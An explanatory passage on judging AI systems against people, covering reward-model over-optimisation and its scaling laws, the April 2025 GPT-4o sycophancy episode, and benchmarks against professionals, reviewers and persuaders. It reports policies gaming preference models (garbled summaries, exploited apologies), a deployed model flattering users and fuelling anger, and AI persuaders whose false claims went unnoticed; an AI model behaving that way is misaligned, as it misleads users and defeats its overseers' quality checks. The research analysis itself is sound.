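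The more important test is whether AI reviews help people judge correctly. The researchers collected pairs of solutions to hard programming problems, one that passed all the tests and one that failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the working program without running either. Reviews from an early version of the critic did not significantly help them. The researchers had drawn many samples to find pairs that were hard to tell apart, but the critic had only one attempt at each review and usually missed the bugs. People can therefore prefer a model's reviews to human ones even if those reviews give them little help on the hardest cases.

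On ordinary ChatGPT data, the reviews seemed more useful. The team ran the critic on answers that one contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second contractor who saw the review agreed 24% of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without reviews, second contractors gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The figures are not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that the critic had singled out. Some second opinions could also be wrong, since OpenAI acknowledged in *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) that bugs the critic invented sometimes led trainers to make labelling mistakes.

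OpenAI later built a code reviewer for everyday use. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe CriticGPT as unsuitable for deployment and explain why they accepted missing some bugs in return for fewer false alarms. They express the value of a comment as

$$pS - K - (1-p)W$$

where p is the probability that the comment is correct, S is what a correct comment saves, K is the cost of checking any comment, and W is the further cost of a false alarm. Suppose a correct comment saves an hour of work, any comment takes 10 minutes to check, and a false alarm wastes another 10. A comment that is right half the time is worth 15 minutes on average. One that is right a fifth of the time loses 6 minutes, even though it sometimes finds a real bug.

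The newer reviewer can search the whole codebase and run programs, which helped it find more serious problems with fewer false alarms. Programmers at OpenAI changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. Among outside users who reacted to a comment, more than 80% reacted positively. The difference between these figures does not measure how far approval exceeds correctness, because they come from different groups and people who react may be unusually pleased. Code changes are also an imperfect measure of correctness, since programmers may follow bad advice or ignore correct comments about trivial problems.

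## What happens when a preference model is optimised harder

Each win rate in the earlier experiments applies to a policy optimised up to a particular point. Further optimisation against the same preference model can keep raising the policy's score while making its outputs worse. This over-optimisation can cause a model that has overtaken human writers to fall behind them again.

Stiennon and colleagues observed over-optimisation in their 2020 summarisation project. They trained policies against an early preference model, varying the KL penalty so that some policies moved much further from the imitation model than others. Labellers compared each policy's summaries with the human references. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With heavier optimisation, labellers liked them less than the preference model predicted, and eventually the model's scores were anti-correlated with the labellers'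 preferences.

At a KL divergence of 250, the policy wrote strange summaries that the preference model scored highly. A summary of a post about a broken fridge began "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" Summaries of posts about gymnastics and about a work computer repeated almost the same misspelled phrases. The summaries still conveyed the rough gist of each post. The preference model had learned from a fairly narrow range of summaries, so its training data probably contained no evidence that people dislike text like this.

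A preference model can also become less reliable well before the text turns to nonsense. The project's larger preference model matched labellers' choices in about 70% of comparisons when both summaries came from the imitation model of the same size, but in only 62% when both came from the preference-trained policy. The policy's summaries were probably harder to compare, since labellers also agreed with one another less often, about 60% of the time rather than 71%.

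### Gao and colleagues' scaling laws

Measuring this curve with people requires many new comparisons at every level of optimisation. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the people with a preference model of 6 billion parameters. They treated this "gold" model's scores as true quality and used it to label pairs of outputs. They then trained smaller preference models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Finally, they took a policy trained to imitate InstructGPT's demonstrations, optimised it against a smaller model, and used the gold model to check whether its outputs had really improved.

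They measured how far optimisation had moved the policy from its starting point as the square root of the KL divergence:

$$d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{init}})}$$

Here π is the optimised policy and π_init is the starting policy. For best-of-n, the divergence depends only on the number of drafts:

$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{best-of-}n}=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$$

It grows slowly, from 0.64 with 4 drafts to 3.2 with 64 and 10 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score R followed one formula for best-of-n and another for reinforcement learning:

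$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The gold score is scaled so that the starting policy scores 0 and one unit is one standard deviation. The coefficient α sets the size of the early gains, and β sets how quickly they erode. Both coefficients differ between the two methods and can vary with the preference model's size and amount of training data.

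Under best-of-n, quality peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Under reinforcement learning, it peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. The best-of-n formula is especially well supported, because the researchers chose it after seeing results for up to 1,000 drafts and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the start, where it implies infinitely fast improvement.

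Suppose, for illustration, that α is 0.8 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n, and that the human demonstrations score 0.6 on average. Quality then peaks at d = 0.8/0.4 = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4, or about 147 drafts. The win rates below assume that output quality has a standard deviation of 1 for both the model and the people.

| Drafts | Distance d | Gold score | Win rate against demonstrations |
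|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 34% |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 47% |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.72 | 53% |
| 147 | 2.00 | 0.80 | 56% |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.76 | 55% |
| 22,000 | 3.00 | 0.60 | 50% |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.53 | 48% |

The system passes the demonstrations at 7 drafts and falls below them again after about 22,000. The preference model's score rises throughout, so it can't be used to detect the decline. The same system loses to human writers with 4 drafts and beats them with 16, so a win or loss holds only for one preference model at one level of optimisation. To find the peak, a developer has to keep checking outputs against some other measure of quality, such as new human comparisons.

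Larger preference models had a smaller β, so they could withstand more optimisation. More comparisons also helped, although preference models trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Policy size mattered less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started better, but both peaked at almost the same distance. A KL penalty, like early stopping, limited how far the policy moved but did not improve quality at a given distance.

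The two methods are hard to compare by how far they move the policy, because reinforcement learning moves it much further for the same improvement. Gao and colleagues found the methods more alike when comparing policies with equal preference-model scores. In that comparison, reinforcement learning did worse at first but reached a higher peak.

### Why quality falls

Random error in the preference model's scores would not by itself cause a decline in quality. In the earlier example of imperfect judges, such error made the highest-scoring draft worse than its score suggested, but higher-scoring drafts were still better on average.

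Harder optimisation lowers quality only if the relationship between score and quality changes at the extremes. Gao and colleagues give the example of a preference model trained on data in which longer answers are always better. The model learns to reward length without limit, so the policy keeps lengthening its answers after the extra text has stopped helping. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a preference model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The policy exploited this until training collapsed.

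Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, argue that true quality changes direction at most once as the number of drafts grows. They state this theorem for any measure of quality, which is too general. If the only good outputs are those between the 50th and 60th percentiles of the preference model's scores and those between the 99th and 99.9th, quality under best-of-n rises, falls, rises again and falls again. It is reasonable to expect a single peak when quality rises and then falls as the score increases, but a developer who sees quality dip can't be sure that the best point has passed.

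Khalaf and colleagues also tested a selection method that favours high-scoring drafts but does not always take the highest. In a simulation where the score was misleading only for the top 5% of responses, from around 50 drafts onwards this method improved true quality by about 10% over ordinary best-of-n. However, choosing how strongly to favour high scores required a sample of outputs whose true quality was known.

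### What later work confirmed and revised

The same rise and fall in quality also appears without a separate preference model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted methods that train the policy directly on preferences. It measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers to the human answers in the dataset. A 2026 survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes.

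Replacing the preference model with explicit criteria doesn't prevent over-optimisation either. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) rewarded a policy for meeting items on a checklist and tested it on a separate medical benchmark. The benchmark score peaked at 31.2% around training step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the training score kept rising to 72%.

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the amount of preference data affects the peak. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their theoretical model, the greatest possible improvement grows roughly as

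$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\;K\}}$$

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence from the starting policy. Once K exceeds about log M, the comparisons contain too little information to support further gains, and additional optimisation risks making the outputs worse. The safe distance therefore depends on how much preference data the developer has.

The experiments used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, smaller preference models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain closely followed the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons, even when random noise had reversed about a third of the labels. For the smallest preference model, log M without the square root fitted almost equally well. Under either rule, returns diminish quickly. If the gain were exactly proportional to the square root of log M, going from 1,000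 comparisons to a million would increase it by only 41%.

A more accurate preference model may not always train a better policy. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained creative-writing policies using language models as judges. Some judges reasoned before giving a verdict and others answered immediately. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of human-written stories, but the immediate judges produced policies with higher peak performance in seven of eight matched comparisons.

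A policy trained with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge peaked at 803 Elo points under the gold model, then fell to 501. On the usual Elo scale, the policy at its peak would win about 85% of comparisons with the later version. By that stage, a policy trained with the same kind of judge, but one that had received no special training, had reached 542, which was higher than the policy trained with the better judge.

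The decline is better established than the ranking of the two kinds of judge. The two kinds differed in training as well as in whether they reasoned. The gold model was also an immediate judge, so it may have missed the same flaws as the immediate judges, which appeared to do better. A smaller follow-up with a different gold model was inconclusive. Larger judges did help, including those larger than the policy they trained.

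### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In all the gold-model experiments, over-optimisation means that a smaller model fails to predict the gold model's choices. Gao and colleagues point out that these experiments leave out a second problem, that people's choices may not match what the developer wants. An April 2025 update to ChatGPT shows how this second problem can affect a released product.

OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o on 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By 27 April, the company could see that this behaviour was unacceptable, so it changed the model's system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

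The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI initially believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also thought user ratings had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. In its first account, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

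Before release, OpenAI's automated evaluations were positive, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. No release test measured sycophancy. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they had not specifically identified sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because users had responded well, and later described this as the wrong call. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user trials look good.

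OpenAI changed the mix of rewards and published no measurements at different levels of training, so this was not a controlled test of over-optimisation. But the problem was similar, because a thumbs-down is usually a useful sign that something went wrong, yet ratings became a worse guide once the model had learned to earn approval. The user trial could not reliably expose the fault because it also relied on users' ratings and preferences. Ziegler and colleagues had warned in 2019 against evaluating a model with the same people who trained it, and here the trainers and evaluators had the same weakness even if they were different people.

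A win rate over human writers can fail in the same way. If judges like flattery, the model's win rate may keep rising after its answers start to get worse.

### Fresh comparisons from the current policy

The main remedy for over-optimisation is to collect new comparisons as the policy changes. Labellers compare outputs from the current policy, and developers retrain the preference model on their choices before optimising further. If the policy has started to apologise needlessly because apologies score well, labellers will see many of these apologies and can reject them. The retrained preference model then learns to score them lower.

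Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If k rounds of training each cover a distance of d/k, and each round works as well as the first, the total gain is

$$R(d)=k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha-\beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k)$$

Collecting fresh comparisons in each of k rounds adds βd log k to the gold score. The formula also implies that four rounds would move the peak four times as far out and make it four times as high. Gao and colleagues cautioned that the benefit could not keep growing indefinitely with more rounds, and that nobody had tested the assumptions.

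Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated rounds of RLHF with a gold reward model in place of human labellers. After one round, the policy's gold score became negative beyond a KL divergence of about 200. When each round restarted from the imitation model, scores after four rounds stayed positive even at large KL divergences. But improvements levelled off after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained.

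The best results came from training each new preference model on all the comparisons collected so far and restarting the policy from the imitation model in every round. Continuing from the previous round's policy, as Gao and colleagues assume in their calculation, worked worst. A policy that had already over-optimised was hard to repair because its outputs had become less varied, which left later training with less to select from.

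New outputs are not enough without new judgements. Raychev and colleagues' policies wrote new stories throughout training, but the same fixed judge compared them, and quality still declined. The new judgements have to come from people or whatever other source defines quality.

New comparisons also correct only the faults that judges notice and dislike. ChatGPT users' ratings were recent feedback on the model's own answers, but they still favoured sycophancy. To extend the range, developers need judges who can recognise the faults that optimisation produces, or outcomes that reveal them.

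## Comparisons with professionals at their own work

Commercial models now learn from demonstrations, human preferences and rewards that a program can check, and they often use tools such as web search. Tests against working professionals show how these systems compare with people, but not how much of the result comes from preference models, because the researchers did not test versions trained without them.

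### Tasks from 44 occupations

Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI built GDPval from tasks in 44 occupations across nine sectors of the US economy. The tasks include planning a factory schedule to clear a backlog and turning a store investigator's notes into a report. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied the requests, any files needed and the finished work. Each task took them about seven hours on average.

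Other professionals in the same occupation then ranked the deliverables without knowing who had made them. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Each model made three attempts at each of the 220 tasks that OpenAI released publicly, and three graders judged each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. The human work and the judging were both far more expert than in the experiments of 2019 to 2022. But each task had only one human deliverable, so the benchmark can't show whether a model would beat the best of several professionals.

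The best model in the original study, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had won or tied 84.9%, Claude Opus 4.7 80.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 67.3%, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). GPT-5.5 lost the other 15.1%, so it beat the professionals more often than it lost to them unless ties made up more than about 70% of its comparisons.

A score this high is probably close to the highest the benchmark can measure. Graders in the original study agreed with one another 71% of the time, so by the earlier calculation for noisy judges, even a model that most graders preferred on every task would win only about 82% of individual comparisons. Ties can raise a "wins or ties" score further, but once a model reaches the mid-80s, its score is a poor measure of how far ahead of the professionals it is.

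Graders rewarded presentation as well as correct work. Claude Opus 4.1 did best overall and was particularly good at layout and formatting, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, and more than half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. It was reasonable to penalize these, since a client would have good reason to complain about them. A prompt that told GPT-5 to check its files, including by viewing each page as an image, removed the squares and raised its win rate by 5 percentage points without improving its knowledge of the job.

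The stylistic clues that weakened the blinding may have helped or hurt the models, but the study did not measure their effect.

A win rate also counts every loss equally, although in some jobs one catastrophic mistake could outweigh many small wins. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other professionals to review tasks that GPT-5 had lost. The reviewers judged the model's work acceptable but weaker than the human's in about half of these cases, and better than the human's in 23%. They rated about 29% bad or worse, including about 3% that would have been catastrophic in real use, such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. Since GPT-5 won 39% of its comparisons, catastrophic work made up at most about 2% of its output.

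GDPval tasks are easier to start than most real work because the request includes all the context, and nobody has to ask the client what they meant, consult a colleague or use the company's own software. When the researchers cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find data and how to format the result, GPT-5 did worse. Models did best on tasks that take a professional less than two hours, and their win rates fell as tasks got longer.

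Checking the model's work takes up much of the time it saves. GPT-5 finished tasks about 90 times as fast as the professionals, but a professional took an average of 109 minutes to assess a deliverable and 404 minutes to do the task from scratch. At GPT-5's 39% win rate, professionals who tried the model once and redid its failures would finish only 1.12 times as fast as if they did every task themselves. If the timings stayed the same and 84.9% of deliverables were good enough, they would finish about 2.3 times as fast.

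### When an AI judges the same tasks

Expert grading is slow and expensive, so other testers use AI judges on GDPval tasks. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a version called GDPval-AA, in which an AI judge compares models' outputs with one another. A high rating there means that a model beats other models, not professionals, so it can't be compared with the 84.9%.

AI judges agree with experts fairly often, but the evidence is limited. OpenAI's automatic grader agreed with human graders 66% of the time, 5 percentage points less often than the humans agreed with one another. *Joules-to-GDP* used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to compare models with the professionals and found that it agreed with human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons. With so few comparisons, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from about 55% to 85%.

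That study also collected a second set of deliverables from experts who had used AI and spent about 23% less time on average. An open model, GLM 5.2, matched or beat these deliverables only about half as often as it did those of experts without AI. The original GDPval comparison therefore shows how a model does against professionals working without AI. That comparison becomes less realistic as more professionals use AI, but it is still the right one for asking whether a model has surpassed unaided people.

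### Whole freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) gives a much less flattering picture of AI systems from about the same time as the original GDPval study. The researchers bought most of its 240 projects from freelancers who had already completed them. The projects cover fields such as game development, architecture, product design and video production. They took people 28.9 hours on average, although half took 11.5 hours or less, and their median price was $200.

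Evaluators compared each AI deliverable with the freelancer's, then decided whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. They used three grades:

- The AI's work falls short of the human work, and a client would not accept it.
- It satisfies the brief as well as the human work does, and a client would accept it.
- It meets that standard and is also better overall than the human work.

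The *automation rate* is the share of projects in the second and third groups. The best system tested in October 2025 reached 2.5%. Mazeika and colleagues had first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional.

Evaluators agreed with one another more than 94% of the time, compared with 71% for GDPval. But nearly every project failed, and two people who each rejected 97.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. The agreement rate alone therefore can't show how well the evaluators would handle close cases.

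Both benchmarks give full credit to work that is as good as the human's, so the rule for ties doesn't explain the gap between 2.5% and 47.6%. The kind of work matters more. Mazeika and colleagues note that earlier benchmarks concentrated on software, research and writing, which models already handled relatively well, whereas much freelance work involves design, audio or video. The projects in their benchmark are also longer, and one serious fault can make a client reject a whole project.

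The length of a project could greatly affect how often a model succeeds. Suppose a project has five parts, a model completes each to a professional standard 47.6% of the time, and the client accepts the project only if all five are good enough. If failures are independent, 2.4% of projects succeed. With a success rate of 84.9% for each part, 44% succeed. A model can therefore often match professionals on separate tasks but rarely finish a whole project, and this could change quickly as the parts improve. The calculation isn't a forecast for the *Remote Labor Index*, because a system that can't edit video will fail every video project, however good it is at other things. The 2.5% figure is more than a year old and a poor guide to what current systems can do.

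### Expert reviews of research papers

Peer review is a useful test because it consists of expert judgement. In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (2026), Gary King and Steven Worthington of Harvard compared AI reviews with those of well-paid experts. The human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that gives academics comments on a draft before they send it to a journal. Specialists choose each reviewer, who reads the whole paper and writes at least a page and a half of suggestions. The reviewers knew that good work could bring them more paid assignments.

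The study covered 124 papers with 134 human reviews. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed every paper twice, first with the same instructions as the human reviewers and no tools, then with a prompt written for the task and access to web search.

Three groups gave verdicts, but they did not all judge the same thing.

| Judge | What they judged | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 134 pairs, each with an AI and a human review | Preferred the AI review in 132 pairs and made no consistent choice in 2 |
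| Three former journal editors | 10 pairs each | Preferred the AI review in 26 of 30 judgements |
| Authors of the papers | Their human reviews only | 65 of 74 rated the quality high or very high |

The authors' ratings show that the human reviews were a strong baseline. The authors did not rate the AI reviews, so the ratings don't show whether they would have preferred those.

GPT-5.5's verdict is the most one-sided and the hardest to interpret, since AI judges may favour AI writing. As precautions, King and Worthington used a judge from a different company, showed it each pair in both orders, and counted a win only if it made the same choice both times. Turner (2026) points out in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that the AI reviews kept their advantage when the researchers rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style or compared only reviews of similar length, so style and length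 can't explain the whole result. But the two models might share ideas about what makes a good review that many researchers would reject.

In the main test, GPT-5.5 ranked the two reviews overall without seeing the paper. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that GPT-5.5 still preferred the AI review in at least 132 pairs when the researchers later gave it the full manuscript.

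The editors are a better check on an AI judge's tastes, and Turner notes they did not know that one review in each pair came from an AI. They preferred the AI review in 26 of their 30 judgements (87%). If the judgements were independent, the margin of error would run from roughly 70% to 95%, so the editors clearly favoured the AI reviews. But there were only three editors, and they had not read the papers. They could tell whether a review was clear, thorough and constructive, but not always whether it had found the paper's real weakness.

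Li (2026) makes this objection in *Is AI review better than human review?*, and Erz (2026) collects others in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*. Critics say that almost all the papers were quantitative, that an AI model had generated the categories for comparing reviews, and that the editors may not have been specialists in the papers' subjects. The objection about the categories matters more for the category scores than for the overall verdicts. The objection about the editors is harder to answer, because a specialist might notice that a fluent review had missed the point.

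King and Worthington compared claims in the reviews with the papers themselves, which partly addresses the worry that the AI reviews only sounded better. EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) reports that 5.5% of assessments of claims in the AI reviews written without tools found an error (57 of 1,039), compared with 15.9% for the human reviews (152 of 956). This is good evidence that the AI reviewer misread papers less often, but it doesn't show whose criticisms mattered more, since a reviewer could avoid mistakes by making only safe and trivial points.

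Researchers are probably the best judges of whether a review understood their paper, although they may prefer a reviewer who asks for less work. Li describes two studies that asked them, with different results. In one, authors rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness. In the other, a survey for the AAAI-26 conference on artificial intelligence, authors preferred the AI reviews in more categories than they preferred the human ones. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) adds that the conference's authors and committee members rated the AI reviews higher for finding technical errors. But the authors complained that the AI reviews were weak on the big picture, dwelt on minor points and ran too long.

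In the Harvard study, former editors usually preferred an AI model's reviews to careful reviews by well-paid humans, and the AI reviews contained fewer false claims. King and Worthington did not measure whether papers improved more after an AI review than after a human one. That would require authors to revise similar papers using either AI or human reviews, and specialists to judge the revised versions.

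### Answers that physicians tried to improve

Experts can also show what a model's answer lacks by trying to improve it. OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) tests models on 5,000 health conversations, using marking criteria written by 262 physicians. In one part of the study, some physicians wrote replies from scratch, and others could revise answers from AI models. The second group improved on answers from OpenAI's September 2024 models, but on average they could not improve on those from its April 2025 models.

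This is a demanding comparison, because a physician who found nothing to correct could keep the model's answer. But a model graded each reply against the criteria, which tends to favour replies that cover many points. Physicians also don't normally write long answers to strangers in a chat window. The result shows that the physicians had little to add by these criteria, but not that patients would have fared better with the model than with a doctor, who can examine them and ask further questions.

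### Persuasion and real donations

The comparisons so far depend mostly on someone's opinion of the work. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) instead measured its effect on readers. Across four experiments with 6,923 participants, an AI system or a person tried to change each participant's mind in a text conversation. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

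The human persuaders were skilled and motivated. The researchers ran a tournament with 1,154 people and invited roughly the top tenth to face the AI. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policies, spent about eight hours on paid research and could win up to £1,000. The professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers.

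| Human persuaders | Change in agreement they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers from the tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

Few other studies compare AI with both the average professional and the best individuals. In the first two experiments, the highest of the 318 estimates for individual persuaders was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI systems. The statistical method pulls unusual individuals' estimates towards their group's average, which could hide an exceptional persuader. But when Hackenburg and colleagues removed that adjustment, no more people appeared to beat the AI than would be expected by chance.

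The AI's lead came largely from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. In a further experiment, debaters studied the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points. But when the researchers made the AI write messages of human length at human speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). At the same length and speed, then, the AI was about as persuasive as some of the world's best debaters. WebGPT likewise beat its demonstrators only when it could make many attempts at each answer.

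In the last experiment, participants talked with an AI or a canvasser and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for years. Compared with the control group, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence. The AI's effect was therefore more than three times as large, but that ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The difference of 14.7 pence is estimated more precisely, with a confidence interval from 11.3 to 18.1 pence.

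A donation is stronger evidence than a reader saying that an appeal seemed convincing, because it is a real outcome. The AI was better than these professionals at raising money in a short text conversation. The result may not carry over to doorstep canvassing, where a person can use their voice and presence, or to conversations between people who know each other.

Persuasiveness is still different from quality in most of the senses that matter to a reader, because a persuader succeeds by moving someone towards an assigned position, whether or not it is right. The number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how persuasive it was (R² = 0.89, where 1 would be a perfect fit). The number of accurate claims predicted this less well (0.75), and false claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as true ones. Participants also couldn't tell when they were being misled.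 The share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with their sense that the other side had lied or made things up.

Most of the change in opinion also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

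To tell whether the AI's conversations were better for the participants, researchers would need to measure other outcomes, such as whether participants knew more true facts afterwards or still agreed with their decision after hearing the other side. The AI might do well on such a test, since some models made more accurate claims than the human persuaders, but others were far less accurate. In the experiments, people felt they had learned from false claims as well as true ones.
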